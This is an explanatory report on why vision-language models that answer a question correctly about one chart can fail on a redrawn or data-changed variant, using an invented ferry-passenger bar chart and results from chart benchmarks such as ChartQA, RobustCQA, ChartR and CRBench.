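# Why AI models that read one chart correctly can fail on a nearly identical one

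## How models read charts, and what counts as a small change

Chart question answering is the task of answering a written question from an image of a chart. Most current systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. People use them on scientific papers, financial reports and dashboards. A model can answer a question correctly on one chart but get it wrong on another that differs only in its colours, labels or numbers. The meaning of such a failure depends on which of these changed.

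### One chart and four changes

Take an invented bar chart of ferry passengers. It shows two routes over four seasons in pairs of bars, blue for the North route and orange for the South route. A legend in the corner explains the colours, the vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 with a mark every 20, and a printed value stands above each bar. The data, in thousands of passengers, are these:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
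|---|---|---|---|---|
| North route (blue) | 42 | 68 | 51 | 27 |
| South route (orange) | 35 | 74 | 38 | 30 |

The question is how many thousand passengers the South route carried in its busiest season. The answer is 74.

Suppose first that a designer redraws the chart with horizontal bars, the South route in green, and the legend, updated to match, below the plot. The data are the same, so the answer is still 74. In *Unraveling the Truth*, Mukhopadhyay, Qidwai and colleagues (2024) redrew charts in this way from the data tables behind an existing test set. They varied colour schemes, patterns, legend positions and grids, and sometimes the type of chart.

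Next, the designer goes back to the original and deletes the printed values. The correct answer is still 74, but a reader now has to judge that the tallest orange bar ends about seven-tenths of the way from the 60 mark to the 80 mark. *ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) counts reading a printed value as textual reasoning and estimating a bar's height against an axis as visual reasoning. Estimating is also less precise, and a careful person might say 75. A fall in accuracy after this change is harder to interpret than a fall after a change of colour, because the task has become more difficult.

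The third change keeps the design and the question but replaces the data. The North route now carries 40, 81, 55 and 33 thousand passengers over the four seasons, and the South route carries 36, 58, 62 and 29 thousand. The busiest season on the South route is now autumn, so the correct answer is 62. A model that still answers 74 is wrong, even though its answers are consistent.

Last, someone rewords the question as "At its seasonal peak, how many thousand people travelled on the South route?" The meaning is the same, so the answer is still 74. Replacing "busiest" with "quietest" in the original question would change only one word, but the answer would become 30.

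The size of an edit to a chart doesn't reliably indicate whether the correct answer should change. If the designer swaps the two colour patches in the legend without changing the bars, the blue bars now represent the South route and the answer becomes 68. *Learning More from Less* (2026) describes pairs of charts with similarly small differences. In one pair, the only difference is that a legend label reads "Critical Influence Zone" instead of "Optimal Influence Zone". In another, the vertical axis goes up to 200 instead of 250. Each edit changes the correct answer to the question about the chart.

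NIST, the US standards institute, uses an international definition of robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". For charts, this means that answers must stay correct, so they may have to change when the chart does. In *LegendBench*, a test built around chart legends, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) state that a reliable reader's answers should stay the same when an edit preserves the link between names and colours, and change when an edit alters that link. An answer that depends on the displayed image in this way is grounded.

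This report is about ordinary changes to charts, such as a different palette or the removal of data labels. People make these edits without a particular model in mind, and ordinary users will meet the errors that result. Researchers also study worst cases, in which an attacker computes a pattern of pixel adjustments, often too faint for people to notice, and refines it until the model answers wrongly.

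### From the image to the answer

A person answering the ferry question finds the South route in the legend, notes that it is orange, picks out the orange bars, sees which is tallest and follows its top across to the axis. If the values are printed on the chart, the last step is just reading a number.

Gillan, Lewis and Rudisill, in *Process and Representation in Graphical Displays*, timed people as they answered eight types of question from scatter plots, line graphs and stacked bar graphs. They distinguished two strategies: looking up values and doing arithmetic on them, and comparing positions by eye. A model that assumed only the first strategy explained 61% of the variance in response times. A model that assumed people made comparisons by eye, and read the total of a stacked bar from its height, explained 91%, with each step taking roughly one second. The ferry question uses both strategies,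 because readers can see which orange bar is tallest but have to look up its value. People also don't go through the steps just once, in order. *The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy* (2025), a survey of research on how people read charts, reports that readers' eyes move repeatedly between the main display, the axes, the legend and the title.

A vision-language model starts from pixels. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the usual three-part design: a visual encoder, a connector (which the report calls a merger) and a language model. The model first cuts the image into small square patches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) gives 16 by 16 pixels as a typical size. The visual encoder turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The connector converts these vectors into a format the language model accepts,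 and often merges neighbouring vectors. In Qwen3-VL, it compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one.

The results are visual tokens. A language model also processes text as tokens, mostly words and pieces of words, and it receives both kinds in one sequence. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors in Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model of the same family, go into the language model's context like those of any other token. The language model then writes the answer one token at a time, using both the image and the question.

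The grid can be coarse. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 in all, then averages them down to 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore covers a square 56 pixels wide. If the vertical axis of the ferry chart is 700 pixels long, one thousand passengers take up 7 pixels and one token spans 8 thousand passengers. The model can still read a bar to the nearest thousand, since a token's vector holds many numbers, but only if the vector for the square where the bar ends records the position of that end within the square.

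In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained their models on images of 224 by 224 pixels, then doubled the width and height for the final tuning because reading text and charts needs fine detail. This raised the number of visual tokens from 256 to 1,024.

Some models have no separate encoder. According to Brown and colleagues, most developers reuse an encoder trained for another purpose, while the makers of Kimi K3 trained one from scratch along with the language model, and some other developers have dropped the encoder and feed patches almost directly to the language model. In Brown and colleagues' own experiments, the encoder-free models did worse on questions about images. The gap was widest on text and charts, and extra parameters did not close it. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) extrapolate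 from smaller training runs and predict that encoder-free models will catch up at around 10²² floating-point operations of training, about a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses, with charts among the earlier subjects to reach parity. But they measured prediction error on held-out data, not the accuracy of answers, and Brown and colleagues still found a deficit in answers at training budgets up to 2.9 × 10²² operations, so it is still an open question whether encoder-free models can catch up on charts.

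Nothing in the design of these models, with or without an encoder, forces them to follow the steps a person takes to read a chart. Both research teams computed the training error on text tokens alone. This kind of training corrects what the model writes, regardless of whether the model consulted the legend first.

### How researchers score the answers

A benchmark for chart question answering is a collection of fixed triples, each made up of a chart, a question and a reference answer. Three benchmarks supply much of the material for research on small changes:

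- ChartQA, by Masry, Do and colleagues (2022), in *ChartQA*, has 20,882 bar, line and pie charts from four websites. People wrote 9,608 of its questions, and a language model generated another 23,111 from written summaries of the charts.
- CharXiv, by Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), has 2,323 charts from scientific preprints. Each comes with four descriptive questions, about such things as titles and axis labels, and one question that takes reasoning.
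- ChartMuseum has 1,162 questions on 928 images from 184 websites. Tang and colleagues wrote all the questions without help from a language model.

For numbers, Masry and colleagues accept any answer within 5% of the reference, and for other answers they require an exact match. They took the rule over from an earlier benchmark, to forgive the small errors that arise when software extracts data from a chart. It is still in use: *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) applies it to several benchmarks. If *y* is the reference answer and *ŷ* the model's, the answer counts as correct when

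|*y* − *ŷ*| / |*y*| ≤ 0.05.

On the original ferry chart, anything from 70.3 to 77.7 passes.

A 5% tolerance would accept any year from 1919 to 2119 when the right answer is 2019, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't apply it to years. The tolerance is strict for differences. The South route carried 6 thousand more passengers than the North route in summer, and a model that misreads each bar by one thousand, in opposite directions, calculates a difference of 4 or 8 thousand and fails. The tolerance can also hide a model's failure to notice new data. If the South route's peak moved from 74 to 77, a model that repeated the old answer would still pass.

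Exact matching treats "3 dollars" and "$3" as different answers, so many researchers use a language model to grade answers instead. Wang and colleagues use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to extract each answer and mark it right or wrong, because the charts in CharXiv are full of Greek letters and mathematical notation that people type in different ways. Tang and colleagues also grade with a language model, and they allow no numerical tolerance. To make that fair, they left out questions that require estimating a number from an unlabelled bar or line.

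Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Chartographer*, checked how much the choice of grader matters. They had two more models regrade 25,560 decisions on charts from ChartMuseum and on new versions of those charts. Any two of the three graders agreed about 98% of the time, and the overall results hardly changed. The three graders could still share some errors, but the choice of grader is unlikely to explain a large drop in accuracy.

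### What one correct answer leaves open

A score of this kind measures only whether the answer was right, and a model could reach 74 on the ferry chart in several ways. It might use the legend to find the orange bars and read the tallest one. It might ignore the legend and read the tallest bar in the whole chart, which is a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on familiar examples without doing the task they were meant to test. It might pick the largest number printed above any bar. Or the chart and its answer might have been in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination, in which case the model could just repeat the answer.

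| How the model gets its answer | Original | Redrawn | Printed values removed | Data changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the legend and reads the tallest orange bar | 74 | 74 | about 74 | 62 |
| Reads the tallest bar of any colour | 74 | 74 | about 74 | 81 |
| Picks the largest number above a bar | 74 | 74 | no number to pick | 81 |
| Repeats a remembered answer | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Correct answer | 74 | 74 | 74 | 62 |

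All four methods succeed on the original chart, and all four could succeed on the redrawn one. Only the new data separate reading the legend from the other methods. A single new chart may not be enough, because the second and third methods would pass again if the South route still had the tallest bar on the chart. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model uses the order of the legend entries to rank the lines in the plot. Its answers can look the same as those of a model that matches names to colours until someone reorders the legend.

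Tang and colleagues tested how well a model can answer questions from a real benchmark using only the text in each chart. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, copy out the text in each ChartQA chart, including any printed values, without seeing the question. The same model then answered the questions from that text with no image, and got 74.1% right, against 87.4% when it had the charts. On ChartMuseum, it got 15.2% right from the text and 61.3% with the charts. The model could therefore answer most ChartQA questions without seeing the bars and lines, though this does not prove that it ignored them when it had the charts.

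## Four explanations and what each predicts

In the data-changed variant of the ferry chart, the correct answer is 62 instead of 74. If a model repeats its earlier answer of 74, Jiang and colleagues call the error a stale prediction. If it gives any other wrong answer, such as 81, they call it a noisy update.

Four explanations could account for errors like these. The model may rely on recall or a shortcut. It may have rarely seen the chart's features together. It may make small reading errors that multiply over several steps. Or its chart reading may be no worse than before, and the test may exaggerate the difference.

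### Recall and shortcuts

A model may recall an answer because of contamination, or it may know the charted fact, such as a country's population, from ordinary text. In both cases it can answer without reading the chart, and its answer will stay the same when the data in the chart changes.

A model that takes a shortcut uses the image, or the wording of the question, but in the wrong way. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that shortcuts cause many of the failures of neural networks. In a small demonstration, they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned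 to tell them apart by position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. All three rules fitted those pictures, so nothing in them showed the network that it was meant to use shape.

The same thing could happen with charts. Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 bar charts of yearly figures and asks for the highest value in each. In 900 of them the values rise every year, so the last bar is the highest. In the other 100, the highest bar is somewhere else. A model that always reads the last bar gets 90% of the answers right. If the developer tests it on new charts from the same source, it will again score about 90%, which will look like evidence that it can find the highest bar. But it will get every falling series wrong, answering 20, for example, when the values fall from 65 to 20.

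The 100 exceptions count against the last-bar rule in training, but they may not be enough to eliminate it. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the usual training method favours simple functions, and that the usual measure of error tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. More data won't necessarily help either, because in a set of 10,000 charts with the same mix, the last-bar rule would still give the right answer for 9,000.

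Geirhos and colleagues describe a shortcut of this kind in a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays, which did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise each hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could make reasonable guesses from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Their examples predate today's vision-language models, which are trained on far larger and more varied data. Still, they argue that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

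Recall and shortcuts lead to different errors. A model that recalls the old answer makes a stale prediction. A model that reads the last bar makes noisy updates, changing its answer whenever that bar changes. A researcher who suspects this rule can predict which charts the model will misread and what wrong answers it will give. An image-free test, which asks the question with the image missing, blank or irrelevant, can reveal recall and any shortcut based on the question's wording, but not the last-bar rule, which depends on the chart.

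### Unfamiliar combinations

A model can also fail without following any false rule, because it has had too little practice with a particular combination of features. Suppose charts come in 12 types, 10 colour palettes, 8 layouts and 6 axis styles, which makes 5,760 combinations. Twelve well-chosen charts could show every one of these features at least once, but would leave 5,748 combinations unseen. A training set that covered 500 combinations could contain every feature many times and still include less than 9% of the total.

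The figures are illustrative. Some combinations make no sense, such as a pie chart with axes, but real charts vary in many more than four ways. A fifth feature with five options would bring the total to 28,800.

The ability to cope with such cases is called compositional generalisation. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero and Barbiero, 2025) describes it as predicting "unknown combinations of known concepts". In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested whether more data produces this ability. They trained image classifiers from scratch on simple pictures with two labelled features, such as a digit and its colour, then tested them on pairings left out of training.

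In one experiment, each feature had three values, and the training data paired each value with only two of its three possible partners. The classifiers were nearly always right on familiar pairings. On new pairings, accuracy at recognising digits fell by around 78%, but accuracy on some other features, such as a shape's orientation, hardly fell.

The researchers then tried a harsher setting, in which each value had only one partner in training, as if every 3 were red and every 7 blue. Even with four times as many pictures, accuracy dropped by 60–80% on new pairings. Digit and colour always change together in such data, so extra pictures of the same pairings can't separate them. Adding more pairings did help, and classifiers that had seen at least three-quarters of the possible pairings got more than 90% right on the rest in most of the datasets.

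Uselis and colleagues connect this improvement to the way the classifiers represented the pictures. The ones that generalised well came close to adding up a separate vector for each feature. In a chart reader, the equivalent would be

**u**(stacked bars, dark background) = **u**(stacked bars) + **u**(dark background).

If the representation has this form, what the model has learned about stacked bars carries over to any background. The researchers proved that when the sum is exact and the vectors are sufficiently independent, a classifier needs to train on only two pairings per value to handle all the rest. For 12 chart types and 12 palettes, that means 24 of the 144 pairings.

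In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) later took up the reverse question of what a model's representations must look like if it can generalise from limited training sets to every combination of features. For features with two values each and a simple linear classifier, they proved that the representations must be additive, and that changing one feature must shift the representation at right angles to the shift from changing any other. They found this structure only in part in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of pretrained image encoders. Encoders with more of it tended to do better on unseen combinations.

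According to *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), reducing the variety of the training pictures raised accuracy on familiar combinations but lowered it on new ones. If a benchmark uses the same conventional designs as the training data, the models that score highest on it could therefore be ones that do badly on other designs.

The number of unfamiliar changes may matter too. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained small image generators on circles and triangles that varied in colour and size. The generators first learned the combinations in the training data, then new combinations that differed from the nearest training example in one feature, and last the one that differed in two. If models that read charts behave similarly, changing the palette, layout and axis style together should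 reduce accuracy more than changing any one of them. But Okawa and colleagues caution against applying their findings directly to large models, and none of these experiments used charts.

If a model reads a chart correctly but fails on a variant that changes only the data, an unfamiliar design is unlikely to be the reason, because the variant keeps the original's type, palette, layout and axis style. The exception is when the new data create something unusual, such as bars that extend below zero. Redrawn charts test this explanation more directly because they change the design itself.

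### Small reading errors that multiply

Without printed values, the ferry question takes about six steps, from finding the South route in the legend to estimating a value on the axis. One mistake usually makes the answer wrong.

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *t* steps succeed with probability *p*ᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to describe language models on long tasks. For chart questions of different lengths, it gives these results:

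| Reliability of each step | One step | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 98% | 98% | 94% | 89% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 53% |

Suppose a designer redraws the chart with smaller text and paler colours, and the reliability of each of the six steps falls from 98% to 90%. The share of correct answers then falls from 89% to 53%. The model is following the same procedure as before and has used no shortcut, even though the drop looks like a collapse.

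The fall is this large only because the change affects every step. If five steps stay at 98% and one drops to 90%, the model still gets 81% of its answers right. A single step would have to drop to about 59% to bring overall accuracy down to 53%. Small losses of legibility therefore best explain a big fall when they affect the whole chart, as blur or low contrast might.

The formula also depends on assumptions that may not hold. Sinha and colleagues assume that each step is equally reliable and that models never correct a mistake, but their own experiments contradict both. When they asked language models to keep a running total over many turns, accuracy per turn declined, partly because models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reasoned before answering avoided this effect. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents and long tasks, calls independent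 compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

Errors in chart reading may also cluster, since a blurred image can spoil all the steps at once. If a model uses six steps that are each 90% reliable, it gets 90% of the answers right when all the errors fall on the same charts, but only 40% when no two errors fall on the same chart. If the errors are independent, the figure is between these two.

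To find out where errors arise, *ChartProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) tests three steps of chart reading separately: perception, such as judging which bar is taller; grounding, which means matching bars to their labels; and simple reasoning, such as ranking or adding up values. It generates the questions from the code that drew each chart, so the correct answers are exact. On bar charts, the open model InternVL-3.5-8B scored between 37% and 54% on the three steps, so a real model's steps can be much less reliable than those in the table.

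A model can still get a question wrong when it can do each step separately. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five open models, 40–76% of wrong answers came on questions where the model could extract the values and do the calculation when asked to do each alone. Combining the steps is another source of error, which the formula leaves out.

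If models read charts imprecisely, their answers should mostly change when the chart does, but inexactly. Many should be near misses, such as a value slightly too high or the value of a neighbouring bar. Removing printed values should also lower accuracy, because the model then has to complete several harder steps instead of one easy one.

### When the test exaggerates the difference

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently if asked twice. Jiang and colleagues report conditional variant accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on data-changed variants, counting only the questions it answered correctly on the original charts. If the score is below 100%, some of the shortfall may be due to chance rather than a failure to generalise.

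Suppose a test has 100 easy questions, which a model gets right 95% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which it gets right 55% of the time. In the first run it answers about 150 correctly, 95 of them easy and 55 hard. If it then gets those 150 questions again, with the same charts, it will answer about 90 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones correctly, or 80% overall. The score drops because some of the correct answers in the first run were lucky. Repeated runs can show how much of a gap is due to luck. When Jiang and colleagues reran five models on ChartMuseum, about two-thirds of the failures recurred.

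New data can also make a question harder. The tallest orange bar exceeds the next tallest by 36 thousand passengers on the original ferry chart, but by only 4 thousand on the data-changed variant. If the chart has no printed values, a model that follows the legend correctly could easily pick the wrong bar and answer 58. That would be a noisy update, but the original chart did not test whether the model could make such a fine comparison. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the question asks for the month when a line peaks. The original chart labels that month on its axis. On one variant, the line peaks at an unlabelled month, so the reader has to infer the month from its neighbours.

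Faulty labels are another possible cause. *ChartREG++* (2026) reports errors in ChartLens-ChartQA, a test of whether models can locate the evidence for an answer. One question asked about the increase in Welsh GDP, which the chart didn't show. If 4% of the reference answers to a set of variants are wrong, a model that reads every chart correctly will appear to fail on that 4%. Label errors on the original charts don't offset this in conditional variant accuracy, because that measure keeps only the questions where the model's answer about the original chart matched the label.

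A well-known case from image recognition shows how large such effects can be. Researchers built the ImageNet-v2 test set to match ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but models scored 11–14 percentage points lower on it. The researchers had tried to make the photographs equally clear by asking people whether each one matched its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that noise in those judgements had biased the matching. After they measured again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

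### How the predictions compare

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. If nearly all the charts with dark backgrounds in its training data were rising line charts, that uneven coverage would create a shortcut. A model that can't make out a faint bar might fall back on a remembered answer. A model that uses a shortcut may also look worse than it is if the variants are harder than the originals. Jiang and colleagues say that the labels "stale prediction" and "noisy update" describe what a model did without explaining why.

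Stale predictions are also less informative when a question has few possible answers. If the answer can only be yes or no and the new data reverse it, every wrong answer from a model that got the original right is a stale prediction. The comparison below is for questions with many possible answers, such as those that ask for a number. It treats recall and shortcuts separately because they predict different errors.

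| Explanation | Stale predictions | Noisy updates | Image-free tests | Printed values removed | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Common | Rare | Well above guessing | Little change if the chart is still recognisable | Same old answer returns |
| Shortcuts | Rare, unless the cue stays the same | Common, with a predictable pattern | Above guessing only if the cue is in the question | Large fall if the cue is a printed number | Same charts fail in the same way |
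| Unfamiliar combinations | Rare | Few, unless new data create an unusual picture | Close to guessing | Fall if the model has seldom seen that design without values | Same designs fail, though answers may vary |
| Multiplying errors | Rare, mostly by coincidence | Common, with many near misses | Close to guessing | Fall, especially on questions with many steps | Some failures change, but hard charts keep failing |
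| Measurement | Rare, unless a label is out of date | Common if variants are harder or labels are wrong | No specific prediction | Fall because the task is harder | Chance failures change, while faulty labels keep causing errors |

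## Experiments that keep the data and change the drawing

A redrawn chart has the same correct answer as the original. So if a model repeatedly answers 74 on the original ferry chart and 58 on a redrawn one, the new appearance must have caused the error. Researchers can find out which parts of a design a model depends on by changing one element at a time.

Some redrawings make charts harder for people to read too, so a fall in a model's accuracy on redrawn charts doesn't show that people would have done better. Suppose the ferry chart has no printed values and a designer stacks the two bars for each season, with the North route at the bottom. The orange segment for summer now runs from 68 to 142, so a reader has to estimate both ends and subtract. Or suppose the designer keeps the bars in pairs but uses a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. If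 the axis is 700 pixels long, the gap between 74 and 75 thousand shrinks from 7 pixels to 2. Either change would make a careful person somewhat less accurate, whereas replacing orange with green would make almost no difference. If the values are printed on the bars, stacking and a logarithmic axis matter little, because the reader can copy the number.

### One element at a time

In 2024, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues built RobustCQA, a test set of redrawn charts. It covers 75 changes, grouped into 22 categories for simple charts and 25 for complex ones, which have two or more data series. They tested models on 400 questions, changing one element at a time, such as the font size, the legend position, the angle of the axis labels or the axis scale. This makes it easier to trace a wrong answer to a particular change, but it leaves out combinations of changes, which should be the hardest cases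 if models struggle with designs they have rarely seen.

The results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, illustrate how much depends on the choice of baseline. These are its scores on simple questions about complex charts:

| Version of the chart | Accuracy | Change from original | Change from plain redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | – | +27 points |
| Redrawn with printed values | 86% | −8 points | +19 points |
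| Plain redrawing, no printed values | 67% | −27 points | – |
| Logarithmic scale | 38% | −56 points | −29 points |
| Horizontal stacked bars | 30% | −64 points | −37 points |

The model scored 56 points lower on the charts with a logarithmic scale than on the original charts. It had already lost 27 of those points on the plain redrawing, which has an ordinary scale and no printed values, so the logarithmic scale accounts for only the other 29. Similarly, stacking the bars horizontally accounts for 37 of the 64 points lost on those charts. Both changes also make values harder for a person to estimate, so even these smaller figures may overstate the weakness specific to the model.

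Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 8 points on redrawn charts that kept their printed values, and another 19 on charts without them. The 8-point drop could be partly chance, but the 19-point drop is too large to be explained by chance. RobustCQA's 400 questions fall into four groups, pairing simple or complex questions with simple or complex charts. If the groups are equal in size, each score in the table is based on 100 questions, and a score of 86% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

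### When the printed values disappear

In *ChartR*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of printed values more directly, by deleting them and leaving the axes, bars, lines and layout unchanged. They made four variants of each of 200 charts: one blurry, one with random pixel noise, one with a watermark, and one without printed values. Each chart comes with a multi-step main question and 4 to 10 smaller questions that cover its steps one by one, for a total of 1,652 questions. A language model graded the answers, with the usual 5% tolerance for numbers.

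They tested twelve models and concluded that accuracy falls sharply on altered charts because models rely on text. The scores of four further models, all from 2025, give a more precise picture. These are the percentages of main questions they answered correctly:

| Model | Original | Noise | Blur | Watermark | No printed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.5 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 90.5 | 86.0 |
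| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.0 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 46.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.5 | 57.5 | 62.0 | 55.0 | 38.0 |

Noise, blur and watermarks made little difference to the scores. Some scores rose, and with 200 main questions, changes of a few points can easily be due to chance. Deleting the printed values halved the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash and lowered the scores of the two open models by 24 and 18.5 points. GPT-5-mini's score fell by only 4.5 points.

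GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had identical scores on the original charts, but their scores differed by more than 40 points when the printed values were removed. A benchmark whose charts mostly have printed values would therefore have rated them as equals. GPT-5-mini still scored 86% on multi-step questions about charts without printed values, which shows that not all vision-language models depend on them.

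The smaller questions help explain why missing numbers do so much harm. Without printed values, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on individual steps fell from 93% to 54%, so it was failing at single readings as well as at long calculations. For two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Chen and colleagues estimated that correcting the values a model had extracted would repair 70–95% of its later errors in tasks such as calculating and comparing. These models could mostly do the arithmetic once they had the right numbers, as the explanation based on multiplying errors predicts.

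Ji and Wang (2025) reported even larger falls in an earlier paper, *Socratic Chart*. They deleted the text labels from ChartQA charts and, in a separate test, stretched the charts horizontally or vertically. Without the labels, GPT-4o scored 50.0%, a reported fall of 35.7 points, and Gemini 2.0 scored 37.2%, a fall of 50 points. On the stretched charts, their scores fell by 14.2 and 34.6 points, respectively. The losses from stretching are surprising because stretching moves a chart's bars and axis together and hides nothing.

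However, the size of these falls depends on the starting score, and Ji and Wang give two for what appears to be the same model. The reported falls imply that GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, scored 78.4% on the original charts, but their main table of ChartQA results lists GPT-4 at 59.8%. If the higher score is right, GPT-4V lost 37.6 points without labels and 19.9 on stretched charts. If the lower one is right, it lost 19.0 and 1.3. Removing the labels lowers the score substantially in both cases, but the evidence that stretching confuses models is much weaker.

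*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used only charts without printed values. Its benchmark, CRBench, has 2,101 questions on synthetic charts and 352 on real ones. Answers are estimates of values and must be within 2% of the true value. For the bar at 74 on the ferry chart, an answer of 75 would be accepted, but 76 would not. People got 79% of the answers right, against 66% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 22% for GPT-4o. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering mostly didn't help, and it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score to 61%.

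The researchers chose the 2% limit because people's estimates in a preliminary study consistently fell within it. People still missed more than a fifth of the questions on the benchmark, so the limit is strict even for them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the low scores show models recognising text rather than reasoning about what they see. But CRBench has no matching charts with printed values, so it can't measure how much a model's score drops when those values are removed. A model might do badly because it estimates poorly, whether or not it normally relies on text.

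The gap between people and the model varied with the type of chart. On synthetic line charts, people scored 94% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 86%. On radar charts, which arrange their axes like the spokes of a wheel, people scored 84% and the model 27%. On area charts, people scored 57% and the model 28%. Area charts are evidently hard for people as well as the model, while radar charts are hard mainly for the model.

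Similar errors occur when models copy a whole chart into a table. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real and synthetic charts without data labels. The models usually produced tables with the right rows and columns, but struggled to fill in the right values. Users can easily notice a missing row, but they have to measure the chart to check a value.

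The same researchers interviewed five people who regularly extract data from charts. One had noticed that a model "often repeats a value in several consecutive cells" instead of reading each one. On the ferry chart, such a model might write 74 for the South route in both summer and autumn. It would still give the right answer for the busiest season but be wrong about autumn by 36 thousand passengers. This is one person's experience, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

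### The design of the axis

When a chart doesn't print its values, a reader has to work them out from the axis. In *Assessing Y-Axis Influence*, Song, Efat and Tavanapong (2026) varied the y-axis design across 7,140 synthetic charts while keeping the fonts, colours and legend positions the same. In September 2025, they asked models to turn each chart into a table. The y-axis in their basic design has six labelled marks starting at zero, like the one on the ferry chart.

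They scored each value by comparing the error with the spacing of the marks. An exact value gets full credit, and an error of a fifth of the gap between two marks, or more, gets none. The marks on the ferry chart are 20 thousand passengers apart, so an error of 2 thousand would earn half credit and an error of 4 thousand nothing. These are the combined scores, out of 100, for a Google model, an open general-purpose model and a small model trained for charts:

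| Design of the vertical axis | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pixtral-12B | TinyChart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic design | 83 | 68 | 73 |
| Three marks | 42 | 29 | 33 |
| Eleven marks | 86 | 79 | 67 |
| Starts above zero | 80 | 42 | 25 |
| Starts below zero | 72 | 11 | 7 |
| Maximum doubled | 44 | 32 | 46 |
| Numbers with commas (7,000) | 83 | 59 | 37 |
| Scientific notation (7.00e+3) | 83 | 72 | 81 |
| Abbreviated numbers (7K) | 47 | 32 | 26 |

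All three models did far worse with three marks, even though the scoring was more lenient. If the ferry chart had marks only at 0, 50 and 100, a model would get some credit until its error reached 10 thousand, so the same misreading would score better than before. With eleven marks the scoring is stricter, yet the two general-purpose models improved. Closely spaced marks leave less distance to estimate by eye, which would help people too.

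Doubling the axis maximum also makes the task harder for anyone. If the ferry chart's axis ran to 200, each bar would be half as tall, and a thousand passengers would take up 3.5 pixels instead of 7.

Task difficulty is much less likely to explain the effect of commas. They don't change the bars and usually make long numbers easier for people to read, yet they cut TinyChart's score from 73 to 37, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was unaffected. Shifting the start of the axis also affected the models unevenly. Song and colleagues did this by raising or lowering every value by the same amount, so the data changed too, but the relative positions of the points stayed the same. Starting the axis below zero lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by 11 points and TinyChart's by 66. These differences fit the idea that each model performs best on the designs that were most common in its training data.

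Song and colleagues also gave the general-purpose models the values of the axis marks. With abbreviated labels, this raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 47 to 61 and Pixtral-12B's from 32 to 59, so part of the problem was reading or converting labels such as "7K". With three marks, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score stayed at 42. Since the model had been given the marks' values, its errors presumably came from estimating positions between them.

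The researchers also multiplied the data by powers of ten, which adds zeros to the axis but leaves every bar at the same height. On charts with three-digit axes, TinyChart's average error was about 0.2 times the distance at which an answer gets no credit. It rose to 27 times that distance with nine digits and 82 times with eleven. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average error stayed below that distance at nine and eleven digits but rose to about four times the distance at fifteen. Song and colleagues found that ChartQA and PlotQA, another widely used dataset, contain far more charts with some axis lengths than with others. Gaps in training data could explain the pattern, but models may also make mistakes when they write out long numbers.

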